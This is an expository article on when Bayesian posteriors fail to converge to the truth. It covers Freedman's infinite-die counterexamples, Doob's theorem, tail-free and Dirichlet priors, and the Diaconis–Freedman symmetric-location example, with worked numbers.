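# When Bayesian inference fails to converge: infinite-dimensional and misspecified models

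## What a posterior is and what it means for it to be consistent

In Bayesian inference, a person spreads probability over a set of hypotheses and revises it as data come in. People who use it commonly expect that enough data will lead them to the truth, whatever they assumed at the start. This is nearly always right for models with a few unknown numbers. It can be wrong when the unknown is a whole function or distribution, or when no hypothesis in the model describes the process that produced the data. Statisticians have been studying when and why these failures happen since the 1960s.

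The prior is the set of weights on the hypotheses before the data. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability which that hypothesis gives to the observed data. Bayes' rule multiplies the two for each hypothesis and rescales the products so that they add up to one. The rescaled weights are the posterior:

posterior(θ) = prior(θ) × likelihood(θ) ÷ (total of prior × likelihood over all hypotheses)

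When the hypotheses form a continuum, the weights become densities and an integral replaces the total.

### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose a coin lands heads with unknown probability θ. If n tosses give S heads, the likelihood of θ is θ^S (1 − θ)^(n − S). Under a uniform prior, which gives every value of θ between 0 and 1 the same density, seven heads in ten tosses lead to a posterior density proportional to θ⁷(1 − θ)³. Its mean is 0.667, and its middle 95%, called a 95% credible interval, runs from 0.39 to 0.89. This interval includes 0.5, the value for a fair coin. After 1,000 tosses with 700 heads, the mean is 0.700 and the interval runs from 0.671 to 0.728, so 0.5 is now far outside it.

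A second person starts out thinking the coin is probably close to fair, with a prior density proportional to θ¹⁹(1 − θ)¹⁹. This person's posterior mean is 0.54 after the ten tosses and 0.692 after the thousand. The two people's posterior means differ by 0.127 after ten tosses and by 0.007 after a thousand.

A third person is certain that the coin does not favour heads and spreads the prior evenly between 0 and 0.5. After the same thousand tosses, 95% of this posterior lies between 0.496 and 0.5. More tosses only concentrate it closer to 0.5, because values above 0.5 have zero prior weight, and multiplying zero by any likelihood still gives zero.

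### Consistency, support and nearness

When observations are drawn independently from a fixed true distribution, the posterior is consistent at that distribution if the posterior probability of each of its neighbourhoods tends to one almost surely as the observations accumulate. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, define consistency as a property of the true distribution and the prior together, so the same prior may give a consistent posterior at one true distribution but not at another.

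A hypothesis is in the support of a prior if every neighbourhood of it has positive prior probability. The uniform prior on the coin gives the single value 0.7 probability zero, but 0.7 is in its support because every interval around it has positive probability. For the third person above, 0.7 is outside the support, so the posterior cannot concentrate around it. Being in the support is therefore necessary for consistency, and much of the theory concerns whether it is sufficient.

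Both definitions depend on what counts as near. The choice matters little for coins, which are close when their chances of heads are close, but it matters for distributions on a line. Two distributions are close in the weak distance when they give nearly the same average to smooth, bounded functions of the data. In practice, this means their cumulative distribution functions nearly coincide. The Hellinger distance compares whole densities f and g. It is the square root of the integral of (√f − √g)², and it ranges from 0 for identical densities to √2 for densities that do not overlap.

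A density can be close to the uniform density in the weak distance but far from it in the Hellinger distance. One example is the density on the interval from 0 to 1 that alternates between 2 and 0 across 1,000 equal strips. Its cumulative distribution function never differs from the uniform one by more than 0.001, so the two are almost the same in the weak distance. Their Hellinger distance is 0.77, and making the strips narrower does not reduce it. *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (Bariletto, Flores and Walker, 2025) uses oscillating densities like this one to explain how a posterior can converge to the right cumulative distribution function while staying far from the right density. Consistency in the weak distance is the easier standard to meet, so failing to meet it is a serious failure.

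### KL divergence, and why the coin works

A further measure of nearness comes from the likelihood itself. The KL divergence of a distribution Q from the true distribution P, named after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, is the average log-likelihood advantage of P over Q per observation, when P produces the data:

KL(P, Q) = sum over outcomes x of P(x) × ln[P(x)/Q(x)]

For a coin with a true chance of heads of 0.7 and a hypothesis of 0.5, the KL divergence is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.2355 − 0.1532 = 0.0823. In ten tosses with seven heads, the likelihood of 0.7 is about 2.3 times that of 0.5. In a thousand tosses with 700 heads, the log-likelihood ratio is 82.3, a factor of roughly 5 × 10³⁵. Against a hypothesis of 0.69, the divergence is only 0.00024 per toss, and the same thousand tosses favour 0.7 by a factor of about 1.3. KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary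 sense, because swapping the two coins changes 0.0823 to 0.0872. It is infinite if Q gives probability zero to tails and P does not, since a single tail then rules out Q.

We can prove from these numbers that the coin posterior converges. Up to a constant that is the same for every θ, the likelihood of θ after n tosses is e^(−n × KL), where KL is the divergence from the observed proportion of heads to θ. By the law of large numbers, the observed proportion approaches the truth, say 0.7. Every value more than 0.05 away from 0.7 then has a divergence of at least 0.0056, and every value within 0.01 has one of at most 0.00024. So the likelihood of any far value, relative to any near value, shrinks at least as fast as e^(−0.0054n). The prior can offset this by at most a fixed factor, one divided by the prior probability of the near interval. Even if that probability is one in a million, about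 2,600 extra tosses cancel the factor. The argument requires only that this probability be positive, that is, that the truth be in the prior's support.

The same argument covers a six-sided die, with six terms in the sum instead of two. Freedman proved the general version in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case* (1963). When the observations take finitely many values, the posterior is consistent exactly at the parameters in the support of the prior. *On the Uniform Consistency of Bayes Estimates for Multinomial Probabilities* (1990) sharpened this for a die with k sides by bounding how tightly posteriors cluster around the observed proportions. The bounds hold for all priors that put a guaranteed minimum weight on every reasonable region, and for every sequence of throws, without even probability-zero exceptions.

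One step in the proof needs the number of faces to be finite, so that a small enough change to the true probabilities produces only a small KL divergence. With infinitely many faces, two distributions can be arbitrarily close and still have an infinite KL divergence. In the same 1963 paper, Freedman built priors for this case that have weight in every neighbourhood of the truth and still lead to a wrong answer.

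### Smooth models with finitely many parameters

Most models in applied statistics, such as a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, have finitely many unknown numbers but continuous data. For smooth families of this kind, Diaconis and Freedman report that the posterior is consistent if and only if the truth is in the support, as with the die.

An example in Schwartz's *On Bayes Procedures* (1965) shows why the word "smooth" is needed. Let θ lie between 1 and 2, with a uniform prior. If θ is exactly 1, the data are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1; if θ is larger, they are uniform on the interval from 0 to 2/θ. Suppose the true value is θ = 1. Among the larger values, those near 2 fit best, because they spread the data over an interval barely longer than 1, while θ = 1.01 spreads them over almost twice that length. The posterior mean is 1.83 after ten observations and tends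 to 2. Giving θ = 1 positive prior probability fixes this. The failure comes from how θ labels the distributions. Values near 2 give almost the right distribution, so forecasts from the original posterior would be good even though it is wrong about θ. Labelling does not explain every failure, however. Schwartz also constructed a one-parameter family with continuous densities, satisfying the standard regularity conditions for maximum likelihood, in which whether the Bayes estimates converge depends on the prior.

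Bariletto and colleagues argue that such cases are not very worrying. They assume that parameters are close exactly when their densities are close in Hellinger distance, which excludes the labelling trick, and that the prior meets a stronger support condition, stated in terms of KL divergence. They then prove that inconsistency requires the model to contain densities that oscillate ever faster and match the true distribution exactly in the limit. A model with finitely many parameters could contain such densities for at most a handful of true distributions, and its designer would have to know the true distribution beforehand to make it one of them. Nonparametric models, they say, are flexible enough to contain such oscillations around nearly every true distribution.

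For smooth finite-dimensional models, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem also describes the shape of the posterior. Kleijn (2013), in *Semiparametric posterior limits*, states it for a model with k real parameters in which different parameter values give different distributions. The theorem assumes that near the truth θ₀ the log-likelihood behaves like a quadratic function whose curvature is non-singular and equal to the Fisher information I, the amount of information about θ in one observation. It also assumes that the prior density is continuous and positive at θ₀, and that for any given distance there are statistical tests that distinguish θ₀ from all parameters farther away than that, with error probabilities that tend to zero. Under these conditions, the largest difference between the probabilities that the posterior and a normal distribution give to the same set tends to zero. The normal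 distribution is centred at an efficient estimate, such as the maximum likelihood estimate in a regular model, and its variance is 1/(nI), or the matrix version of that when k exceeds one.

The limit does not depend on the prior. For the coin, I = 1/(θ(1 − θ)), and after 1,000 tosses the theorem gives an approximate interval of 0.672 to 0.728, compared with the exact interval of 0.671 to 0.728. After ten tosses the approximation is much worse, at 0.42 to 0.98 compared with 0.39 to 0.89. Kleijn suggests that in smooth models the approximation becomes trustworthy somewhere between several hundred and several thousand observations.

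The Bernstein–von Mises theorem matters most for interpreting credible intervals. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability, which depends on the chosen prior. Its coverage is the share of repeated data sets in which the interval contains the true value. Consistency alone does not guarantee 95% coverage, because a posterior can concentrate around the true value while its intervals are always too narrow. Under the theorem, coverage tends to 95% as the sample grows, so with a large sample, even someone who does not accept the prior can treat the interval as an approximate 95% confidence interval.

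### Doob's theorem

The results so far rely on finite dimension, but Joseph Doob proved a consistency theorem in the late 1940s that does not. Miller (2018), in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*, gives the full statement and proof. The theorem assumes that the observations and the hypotheses belong to Borel subsets of complete separable metric spaces, a mild condition that allows the usual spaces of functions and distributions. It also assumes that the probability of any event varies measurably with the hypothesis θ, and that different hypotheses give different distributions. Then, for any prior, there is a set of hypotheses with prior probability one such that the posterior is consistent at every hypothesis in the set when the data are independent draws from that hypothesis's distribution.

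The proof is short in outline and does not depend on dimension. Suppose θ is drawn from the prior and the data are then drawn from the distribution given by θ. For any set B of hypotheses, the posterior probability of B is a martingale: its expected value after the next observation equals its present value. A bounded martingale converges, and here the limit is the probability of B given the whole infinite sequence of data. That sequence determines θ, because the long-run frequencies determine the distribution and the distribution determines the hypothesis. The limit is therefore one if θ is in B and zero if not. Applying this to a countable family of sets that generates all the neighbourhoods completes the argument, apart from a measurability step that Miller describes as the hard part.

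The assumption that observations are independent draws from one distribution matters. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008) gives an example in which the analogue of Doob's theorem fails for observations that are independent but have different distributions. This can happen when a signal halves in strength with each measurement while the noise stays the same. Infinitely many such measurements provide only a finite amount of information, so the posterior never narrows to a point.

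By Doob's theorem, a person who believes the prior can be certain that the posterior will converge to the truth. Freedman calls the result "completely satisfactory" when nature picks the parameter by a random mechanism with known probabilities. The theorem also guarantees convergence when the prior gives positive probability to the truth itself, and not merely to its neighbourhoods. The truth then cannot belong to a set of prior probability zero, which is the only place the theorem allows exceptions. Bariletto and Walker (2025) use this step in one of their proofs in *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency*. If the prior gives positive weight to every hypothesis on a countable list, the posterior therefore converges whichever of them is true.

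Doob's theorem is less useful to someone who treats the truth as fixed but unknown and the prior as a convenient device. Such a person needs to know which truths belong to the exceptional set, and the theorem does not identify them. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) illustrates this with a prior that puts all its mass on θ = 0. The posterior then stays concentrated at zero forever, yet the theorem's conclusion still holds because the set of all other real numbers has prior probability zero. Miller replies that this shows only what a bad prior does. In a finite-dimensional model, one can choose a prior with positive density everywhere, and the exceptional set then has zero volume.

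That reply is fair, but it relies on volume as a neutral measure of how much has been left out. Function spaces have no counterpart to volume, and Diaconis and Freedman point out that a set that is negligible under one measure may be large under another. "Probability zero" then means only that the set is negligible under the prior in dispute. Kleijn (2016) likewise notes in *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* that the exceptional set can be considered small in parametric applications but can become very large in nonparametric ones.

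Diaconis and Freedman agree that a person with a sharp, sincere prior should use it and ignore the exceptional set, but they doubt that many people have one. A statistician usually knows a few rough facts, such as the likely size of a key quantity, and chooses the rest of the prior for mathematical convenience. The data override those choices in a low-dimensional problem, but in a high-dimensional one the choices can determine the answer however much data arrives. Diaconis and Freedman also give a reason for committed subjectivists, who do not believe in a "true" parameter, to care about consistency. Under mild continuity conditions, a posterior is consistent at every truth if and only if a person with any other prior is certain that the two of them will come to agree, in the weak sense, about future observations. If the posterior is inconsistent, some other reasonable person may therefore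 not be certain that evidence will settle their disagreement.

### Two different failures

A posterior can fail to converge to the truth even when the truth lies in the support of its prior. The prior gives weight to hypotheses near the truth, but updating on the data shifts that weight elsewhere. This failure comes from how the prior distributes its weight, and a different prior over the same hypotheses can fix it. Freedman's theorem rules the failure out when there are finitely many possible outcomes, so it is mainly a problem in infinite-dimensional models.

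Misspecification, where the truth is outside the model, can happen with a single parameter. Suppose a machine produces heads and tails in strict alternation, and an observer models the tosses as independent, with a uniform prior on the probability of heads, θ. After 1,000 tosses the posterior is concentrated around 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.016. It gives each coming toss about an even chance of heads, although someone who had noticed the pattern could predict every toss. No value of θ describes the machine, so the observer has to change the model because no prior on θ will help.

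## A die with infinitely many faces: convergence to the wrong answer

Freedman's guarantee for finitely many outcomes fails for a die with infinitely many faces, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The unknown is an infinite list of probabilities that add up to one. Diaconis and Freedman regard estimating such a list as the simplest natural nonparametric problem, and they point out that all the paradoxes of inconsistency already appear in it.

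If a coin has chance p of heads, the number of tosses up to and including the first head has the geometric distribution with parameter p, which gives each positive integer i probability p(1 − p)^(i − 1). In Freedman's 1963 example, the data are geometric with parameter 1/4, and the prior gives positive probability to every weak neighbourhood of that distribution. The posterior nevertheless converges to the geometric distribution with parameter 3/4 for almost every data sequence.

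The error is large. The true distribution gives 1 a probability of one quarter and has a mean of 4, while the posterior converges to a distribution that gives 1 a probability of three quarters and has a mean of 1.33. Anyone who counted the ones would notice the discrepancy. A stricter notion of nearness, such as Hellinger distance, would not have exposed the problem with the prior beforehand, because weak convergence and Hellinger convergence are equivalent on the integers.

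### A small version of the example

A simplified prior shows the mechanism. We can cap the true distribution at k by recording every number above k as k. The capped distribution matches the truth on all integers below k and puts the remaining probability, (3/4)^(k − 1), on k. This probability tends to zero as k grows, so the capped distributions come arbitrarily close to the truth. Any prior that gives each of them positive weight therefore has the truth in its support.

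Half the prior probability now goes to the wrong geometric distribution, with parameter 3/4, and the other half is divided among the capped distributions. Each observation x multiplies the likelihood of the truth, relative to the wrong geometric, by 3^(x − 2). Since x averages 4, the typical factor is 9 per observation. A distribution capped at k fits at least as well as the truth until a number above k appears. Its likelihood then drops to zero permanently.

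So after n observations, the only capped distributions left are those with k at or above the largest number seen so far, and the data favour them by a factor of about 9^n. The result depends on their prior weight. Under the first prior, the weight of the distribution capped at k is proportional to 10^(−1.5^k/10). The first five caps get 0.151, 0.127, 0.098, 0.066 and 0.037, but the cap at 18 gets only about 10^−148. Under the second prior, the weights halve at each step (1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on). The table gives the posterior odds under both priors for samples whose average is 4 and whose largest value is the median maximum for that sample size.

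| Observations | Largest value | Odds with fast-shrinking weights | Odds with halving weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10^4 to 1 for the capped distributions | 10^7 to 1 for the capped distributions |
| 100 | 18 | 10^52 to 1 for the wrong geometric | 10^91 to 1 for the capped distributions |
| 1,000 | 26 | 10^2833 to 1 for the wrong geometric | 10^947 to 1 for the capped distributions |

The two priors give positive weight to exactly the same hypotheses, but the posterior converges to the truth only under the halving weights. Under the fast-shrinking weights, it is nearly right after ten observations but badly wrong after a hundred, and more data does not correct it. Each tenfold increase in the sample raises the largest value by about 8. This multiplies the exponent of the lost prior weight by 1.5^8, or about 26, while the exponent of the evidence grows only tenfold.

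With a coin, the prior can offset the likelihood by at most a fixed factor, because the data never rule out the hypotheses near the truth. But rolls of the infinite die rule out these hypotheses one after another, so the factor grows without limit.

The zero probabilities simplify the arithmetic, but the example also works without them. Let hypothesis k match the truth exactly on the integers 1 to k, and let it keep the true total probability, (3/4)^k, for everything beyond. Past k + 1, let each integer be ε times as probable as the one before, where the true ratio is 3/4. The KL divergence of this hypothesis from the truth is close to (3/4)^k × (3 ln(1/ε) − 2.25). For every k, some ε makes it equal to 3; for k = 10, that ε is about one in 110 million. The hypotheses then approach the truth as k grows, but each observation still lowers the log-likelihood of every one of them, relative to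 the truth, by 3 on average. The average loss for the wrong geometric is only 2 ln 3, or 2.20, so on average an observation more than doubles its odds against each of them. However, the likelihood of hypothesis k falls relative to the truth only when a number above k + 1 turns up, so at any sample size the hypotheses with very large k still fit as well as the truth. Their prior weights must therefore shrink fast for the example to work.

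As Kleijn describes it, Freedman's own prior includes one sequence of hypotheses that converges to the wrong distribution and another that converges to the truth. The prior gives the wrong distribution itself no probability. The prior weights on the sequence converging to the truth fall so quickly that its share of the posterior tends to zero, and the posterior moves further and further along the other sequence.

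Freedman proved that this failure can occur with distributions other than those with parameters 1/4 and 3/4. For any true distribution with infinitely many possible values, and any spurious distribution, some prior has the true distribution in its support but gives a posterior that converges to the spurious one. The probabilities in the spurious "distribution" may even add up to less than one, as if some of the probability had escaped to infinity. He explains that a finite sample carries information about only finitely many integers, but we use the posterior to draw conclusions about all of them. This causes trouble if the prior has "a serious prejudice about the shape of the tails".

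### How common failure is

Since this kind of prior is built using knowledge of the truth, some statisticians dismissed the example as a contrived coincidence. Freedman answered in 1965 with a theorem about all truths and all priors on the infinite die. The theorem uses a topological notion of a negligible set, called a set of the first category. A set is nowhere dense if every open region contains a smaller open region with no points of the set. The integers are nowhere dense on the real line. A set is of the first category if countably many closed, nowhere dense sets cover it. The rational numbers are of the first category because they are a countable collection of single points, even though every interval contains some of them.

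Freedman's theorem concerns all pairs of a true distribution and a prior, where two pairs are close if both their truths and their priors are close in the weak sense. It states that the pairs with a consistent posterior form a set of the first category. In the version that Kleijn gives, the posterior for the remaining pairs typically keeps moving instead of converging to one wrong answer. For any nonempty open set of distributions, however far from the truth, the posterior probability of that set, averaged over data sets of size n, comes arbitrarily close to one at infinitely many values of n.

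The proof uses a simpler kind of elimination. Any prior has arbitrarily close neighbours that put all their weight on finitely many distributions. One of these distributions, Q, gives every integer positive probability, and each of the others omits some integer. If the true distribution also gives every integer positive probability, each omitted integer eventually appears and rules out the distributions that omit it. With geometric data of parameter 1/4, a distribution that omits the number 9 is ruled out after about 40 observations on average. Eventually only Q remains, even if its prior weight was one in a million and another distribution was much closer to the truth.

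Small changes in the truth and the prior only slightly change the posterior after a given number of observations. So the pairs of truth and prior whose posterior lies almost entirely near Q at some late time form an open set, which is dense by the argument above. Repeating this for countably many Q that together approximate every distribution excludes only a first-category set of pairs. For all other pairs, the posterior concentrates near each Q infinitely often.

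This result is compatible with Doob's theorem, by which anyone who believes a prior can be certain that its posterior will converge, because "most" means different things in the two results. A set can be of the first category and still have probability one. For example, we can list the rational numbers between 0 and 1 and cover the first with an interval of length ε/2, the second with one of length ε/4, and so on. The intervals have total length at most ε, but the points they leave uncovered form a closed, nowhere dense set. If we do this for ε = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the union of the uncovered sets is of the first category, yet a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 belongs to it with probability one.

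Freedman constructed a prior that gives positive probability to every open set of distributions but is consistent only when the true distribution lies in a particular set of first category. By Doob's theorem, that set has prior probability one, even though almost every distribution, in the topological sense, lies outside it.

Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Schnorr Randomness and Effective Bayesian Consistency and Inconsistency*, use the theory of computation to study which truths the posterior converges to. They consider Schnorr random truths, roughly those that no computable test identifies as untypical of the prior. For a computable prior on the infinite die, under mild conditions, the posterior converges at all of these truths, at least as judged by neighbourhoods whose prior probability a computer can calculate. They also show that every open region of prior-truth pairs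 contains a pair for which convergence fails even though both the prior and the truth are computable. An algorithm can therefore write down explicit examples of failure.

These results don't measure how often a working statistician will encounter an inconsistent posterior. The topological count covers all possible priors, including sensible ones with a stray lump of probability added. Kleijn thinks we can conclude from Freedman's theorem only that a condition is missing, and Schwartz had already published such a condition, KL support, when the theorem appeared. The prior in the small example above fails this condition because every hypothesis with positive prior weight has a KL divergence of at least 2.19 from the truth.

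### Stick-breaking and tail-free priors

According to Diaconis and Freedman, Bayesians tended to respond to the 1963 example that "nobody would ever use a prior like that". Freedman had proposed usable alternatives in the same paper. The simplest divides a stick of length one into pieces. The first piece is a random fraction S₁ of the stick, and its length is the probability of the integer 1. The second piece is a random fraction S₂ of the remainder, and its length is the probability of the integer 2, and so on. Fractions of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25 would give the first three integers probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.075 and leave 0.225 for the rest. The fractions are independent and, in the simplest case, uniform between 0 and 1.

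Cut i, written S_i, is the probability that an observation equals i, given that it is at least i. An observation of 3 therefore amounts to three coin tosses, with tails for cuts 1 and 2 and heads for cut 3. If n_i observations equal i and m_i exceed it, the likelihood is the product over i of S_i^n_i × (1 − S_i)^m_i. The cuts are independent under the prior and each factor involves only one cut, so the cuts are also independent under the posterior. The argument for the coin then applies to each cut separately. The first k cuts determine the first k probabilities, and on the integers weak convergence means convergence of each probability, so the posterior is consistent at every true distribution. If the true distribution never produces numbers as large as i, cut i gets no data, but with enough observations the earlier cuts leave almost none of the stick for it to divide.

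For geometric data with parameter 1/4, every cut has a true value of 1/4. In a thousand observations, the first cut gets a thousand tosses, the tenth about 75 and the twentieth about 4. The posterior for the twentieth cut is still close to the prior, but this does not harm the estimates of the early cuts. In the inconsistent example, each hypothesis that was right about the first k integers also specified a particular, badly wrong tail, so evidence about the tail moved the posterior away from the correct probabilities for those early integers.

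Freedman called priors without such ties tail-free. His general definition lets the first N probabilities have an essentially arbitrary joint distribution and divides the remaining probability by independent cuts. The cuts need not be uniform, but each must have positive probability of falling in any interval, and their expected values must add up to infinity so that they use up the whole stick. Tail-free priors can approximate any prior because weak closeness between two priors depends, up to a small error, on finitely many of the probabilities. A statistician can copy the joint distribution of the first N from the original prior, spread a little extra weight over any gaps in it, and complete the rest by stick-breaking. Every prior on the infinite die therefore has consistent priors arbitrarily close to it, as well as the inconsistent ones from Freedman's 1965 theorem.

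Fabius (1964), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates*, extended the idea to data on the interval from 0 to 1. He divides the interval into pieces and repeatedly divides those pieces, with independent random splits of the probability at each level. Each level has finitely many pieces, so Freedman's theorem for an ordinary die applies. Because the pieces become arbitrarily short, this is enough for weak consistency.

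The best-known tail-free priors are the Dirichlet priors. On the integers, a Dirichlet prior has a positive number a_i for each integer i, with a finite total A. Cut i then has a beta distribution with parameters a_i and a_(i+1) + a_(i+2) + …, the type of density that the second person in the coin example used. After n observations, of which n_i equal i, the probability that the next one equals i is

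(a_i + n_i) ÷ (A + n)

The numbers a_i act like imaginary earlier observations, A of them in all, and real observations eventually outnumber them.

Credible sets can still have poor coverage, even with closely related priors. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for the Pitman-Yor process of nonnegative type* (2021) studies a widely used generalisation of the Dirichlet prior. For discrete data, its posterior is consistent, and its credible sets are valid if the true probabilities decrease fast enough. Otherwise, the posterior can have a bias that shrinks too slowly, and in simulations that did not correct this bias, coverage could be arbitrarily low.

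### Adding one ordinary hypothesis

In *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case*, Freedman and Diaconis (1983) used tail-free priors to answer the objection that only contrived priors fail. They showed that a mixture of a tail-free prior and a single point mass can be inconsistent, even when the tail-free prior is a Dirichlet prior. Such mixtures resemble the priors that Harold Jeffreys recommended for testing whether data follow a single exact distribution, which put some of the prior probability on that distribution and spread the rest over the alternatives.

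In their example with a Dirichlet prior, the lump sits on a distribution with a long tail. To see how this can go wrong, suppose the Dirichlet part has a_i = 2^(−i), so that A = 1, and gets half the prior probability. The other half goes on the distribution under which a value of i or more has probability 1/i. Suppose the true probability is 1/√i, which gives an even longer tail. In a thousand observations, the median largest value is about 2.1 million. The Dirichlet part gives that value, when it first appears, a probability below 2^(−2,000,000), so it gives the whole sample a probability of less than 10^−600,000. The lump gives the sample a probability of around 10^−1,700. The posterior therefore puts practically all its weight on the lump, even though the lump is false. Under the lump, 50% of observations should be ones, but the true figure is 29%.

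More data make this worse, because the largest value grows roughly like n², while the log-likelihood of the lump falls only in proportion to n. A statistician running the test would report ever stronger evidence for a false hypothesis. Without the lump, the same Dirichlet prior would converge to the truth. Rescaling would remove the tiny probability it gives the sample, which matters only when a rival hypothesis gave large numbers higher probability from the start. Giving large integers more weight, for instance with a_i = 1/(i(i + 1)), fixes the problem for this particular truth, because the log-probability penalty for new numbers then grows more slowly than the sample size.

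Any mixture of finitely many consistent priors is consistent, but a point mass is not a consistent prior, because its posterior stays at the same point whatever the data. Freedman and Diaconis also showed that a mixture of countably many Dirichlet priors can be inconsistent, although each component is consistent. Such a mixture is consistent if the totals A of its components stay below some fixed bound. A Dirichlet prior with a very large A acts like a very large imaginary sample and stays close to a single distribution until the real data outnumber that sample. If the totals are unbounded, some components act almost like point masses at every sample size.

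## Ordinary-looking priors that fail: unknown location and many-covariate regression

Freedman's 1963 example used a prior designed to fail. In 1986, Diaconis and Freedman published an example with a prior that the statistician S. R. Dalal had suggested for everyday use. In this example, someone measures a fixed quantity many times in order to estimate it. The errors are symmetric, so an error of +3 is as likely as one of −3, but their distribution is otherwise unknown.

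Each observation is X_i = θ + ε_i, where θ is the unknown centre and the errors ε_i are independent draws from an unknown distribution that is symmetric about zero. Without the symmetry, θ would not be uniquely defined, because adding one to θ and subtracting one from every error would give the same observations.

Diaconis and Freedman put a standard normal prior on θ. For the errors they use Dalal's construction, which draws a distribution from a Dirichlet prior and averages it with its mirror image. The Dirichlet prior's base density, which describes where its imaginary earlier observations lie, is the Cauchy density, proportional to 1/(1 + x²). It has a single peak like the normal density but much heavier tails. The resulting prior gives positive probability to every weak neighbourhood of every symmetric error distribution, so the truth is always in its support.

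### Why the posterior treats the errors as Cauchy

Dirichlet priors produce only discrete distributions, under which values repeat. With A imaginary observations, the error that follows the first n is a fresh draw from the base with probability A/(A + n). Otherwise it copies an earlier error, with the sign kept or flipped at random. But real errors with a continuous density never repeat, so under the model they must all be separate draws from the Cauchy base, unless θ lies exactly halfway between two observations. In that case, one error can be the mirror image of the other.

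The posterior for θ therefore has a continuous part and a set of lumps at the midpoints between pairs of observations. The density of the continuous part is proportional to

prior density of θ × product over all observations of 1/(1 + (X_i − θ)²)

This is exactly the posterior we would get by assuming that the errors are Cauchy. The weight of each lump contains the same product, evaluated at the midpoint. The prior on the errors was supposed to let the data determine the shape of the error distribution, but the data hardly affect the shape used to estimate θ.

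Diaconis and Freedman construct an error density for which the continuous part dominates and gives the wrong answer. The density is infinitely differentiable, symmetric and zero outside a bounded interval, with its highest peak at zero and a lower peak on each side. When the true centre is zero, the posterior mean in large samples is close to γ or −γ, each with probability about one half, for some nonzero γ. The sample mean and median both converge to the true centre. The result also holds if any t-distribution replaces the Cauchy base. A companion paper, *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates of Location* (1986), gives the technical details.

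### The calculation with two error values

A simple case shows where γ comes from. Suppose the true centre is zero and each error is +a or −a with equal probability. Up to a constant, the average Cauchy log-loss of a proposed centre θ (minus its average log-likelihood per observation) is

H(θ) = ½ ln[1 + (a − θ)²] + ½ ln[1 + (a + θ)²] = ½ ln[1 + 2a² + 2θ² + (a² − θ²)²]

The expression in the last bracket is a quadratic in θ², with its minimum at θ² = a² − 1. If a is at most 1, the loss is smallest at the true centre, θ = 0. If a is greater than 1, the loss is smallest at θ = ±√(a² − 1) and has a local maximum at the true centre.

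For a = 2, the minima are at ±1.73, where the loss is ln 4 (1.386), compared with ln 5 (1.609) at the true centre. With a hundred observations split evenly between +2 and −2, the Cauchy likelihood is about 5 billion times higher at either minimum than at the true centre. The normal prior density on θ is only 4.5 times higher at the true centre than at either minimum.

Heavy tails make this possible. Moving the proposed centre from 0 to 1.73 cuts the loss on each observation at +2 from 1.61 to 0.07, but raises the loss on each observation at −2 only from 1.61 to 2.70. A small surplus of observations on one side is then enough to favour the wrong value on that side. With 52 observations at +2 and 48 at −2, the Cauchy likelihood at 1.73 is about 38,000 times that at −1.73. As the surplus keeps changing sign, the posterior jumps between the two wrong values.

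This calculation illustrates only the Cauchy part of the posterior, and it uses two-valued errors instead of Diaconis and Freedman's density. With exactly two values the observations repeat, and the posterior under the full Dirichlet model would concentrate on the true centre. A distribution symmetric about zero can give each observed value a probability of one half. A distribution symmetric about 1.73 must also give probability to mirror images that never occur, which leaves at most one quarter for each observed value. The odds on the true centre would therefore roughly double with every observation.

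Spreading each value into a narrow, smooth peak removes the repeated observations and leaves the Cauchy calculation almost unchanged. We can also move 10% of the probability to a peak at zero, narrow enough to be the tallest of the three. The loss is then smallest near ±1.58, where it is 1.380, compared with 1.448 at the true location. The midpoints between observations lie near 0, ±1 and ±2, where the loss is at least 1.417, so the lumps there become negligible as the sample grows. With a hundred observations in these proportions, the Cauchy likelihood is already about a thousand times higher at the wrong values than at the true one.

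Yuling Yao (2019), in *The second coming of Cauchy*, doubts that this behaviour should count as a failure. If the data form two clusters and the model has only one peak, a posterior concentrated in the empty middle seems worse to Yao. That is reasonable if the goal is to describe the data with a single peak. But the location model defines θ as the centre of symmetry and allows errors of any symmetric shape, so ±1.58 is wrong for this model.

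### When the same prior works

According to Diaconis and Freedman, the posterior mean is consistent under the Cauchy base if the true error density is strongly unimodal, meaning that it rises to a single peak and then falls. The loss calculation makes this plausible, because a symmetric density of this kind is a mixture of uniform densities on intervals centred at zero, and the average Cauchy loss for each of these is lowest at the centre.

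A different base density can prevent this failure for every symmetric error density. Diaconis and Freedman state the condition as a base density with a convex logarithm. No density on the whole line has one, so they presumably mean that the log-loss, which is minus the logarithm, is convex. The average loss is then convex and symmetric about the true centre, so it has a minimum there. A normal base meets the condition because its loss is the squared error. The Cauchy loss ln(1 + x²) is convex only between −1 and 1, which is why the two-valued example starts to fail when a exceeds 1.

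Tail-free priors solved the problem for the infinite die, but they do not solve this one in general. Hani Doss did similar calculations for tail-free and related priors, and Diaconis and Freedman describe his results as roughly parallel to theirs. Inconsistency can also occur without a Dirichlet prior. Diaconis and Freedman report that it can arise for similar reasons in several published methods, which assume the error density belongs to a parametric family and put a prior on the family's parameters.

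### Objections and replies

Some critics objected that the three-peaked density is not really in the support of the prior, since a Dirichlet prior produces discrete distributions with probability one. But the density meets the definition of support. Diaconis and Freedman add that a Dirichlet prior gives probability zero to each individual distribution, so after any failure a critic can find some property that separates the troublesome distribution from a set of prior probability one. Because critics can always raise this kind of objection, it does not help anyone choose a prior beforehand.

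Andrew Barron, in the discussion printed with Diaconis and Freedman's paper, argued that the Dirichlet is a poor choice of prior. Averaging over it gives the data an exponentially smaller likelihood than any model of independent draws from one distribution does. This is because draws from a Dirichlet-distributed distribution tend to repeat. With A = 1, the probability that n draws are all different is 1/n!, which is one in 3.6 million for ten draws and about 10^−158 for a hundred. A person who holds this prior should be almost certain that measurement errors will repeat, but errors on a continuous scale never do.

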